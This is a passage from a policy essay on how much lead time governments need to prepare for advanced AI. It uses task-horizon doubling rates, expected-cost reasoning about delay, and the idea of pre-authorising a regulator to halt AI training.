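| Time needed to prepare | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 92 hours | 59 hours |
| 18 months | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 years | 5 hours | 20 minutes |

In November 2026, METR put the horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, or a working week. By then, only the six-month response could still be ready in time at either rate. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working month in about July 2027. To be ready by that date, a government that needed three years would have had to start in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, its first prominent reasoning model. AI could only do 20-minute tasks then, so few politicians would have launched a major programme.

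To use the table, a government has to forecast how fast the horizon will grow. The forecast has to show how much risk the government would run by starting later, which doesn't require an accurate arrival date. Ord gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 20% chance within five, or roughly 5% for each of the fourth and fifth years. If a government delayed a three-year project by one year, there would be about a 5% chance that AI arrived during the extra year, before the protection was ready. If the project would prevent $100 billion of damage, the delay would cost $5 billion on average and would make sense only if it saved more than that. Someone who put the chance at 2% would still expect the delay to cost $2 billion, so people with very different median arrival dates could agree to start now.

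The other way to deal with lead time is to leave less to do after the alarm. Dutch engineers spent about six years building the Maeslant storm surge barrier, but its gates close in a few hours. Likewise, a parliament could now pass a law that lets a regulator halt AI training under stated conditions. The regulator could then hire inspectors and rehearse with the companies before it needs to use that power. Once AI met the conditions, the regulator would only have to order the halt.

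Governments would have to keep such plans up to date. Mengesha and colleagues note that the American scenarios from the 2000s kept shaping emergency planning long after the threats had changed. Governments would also have to do the slow work early. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, after AI had reached month-long tasks at either rate in the table.
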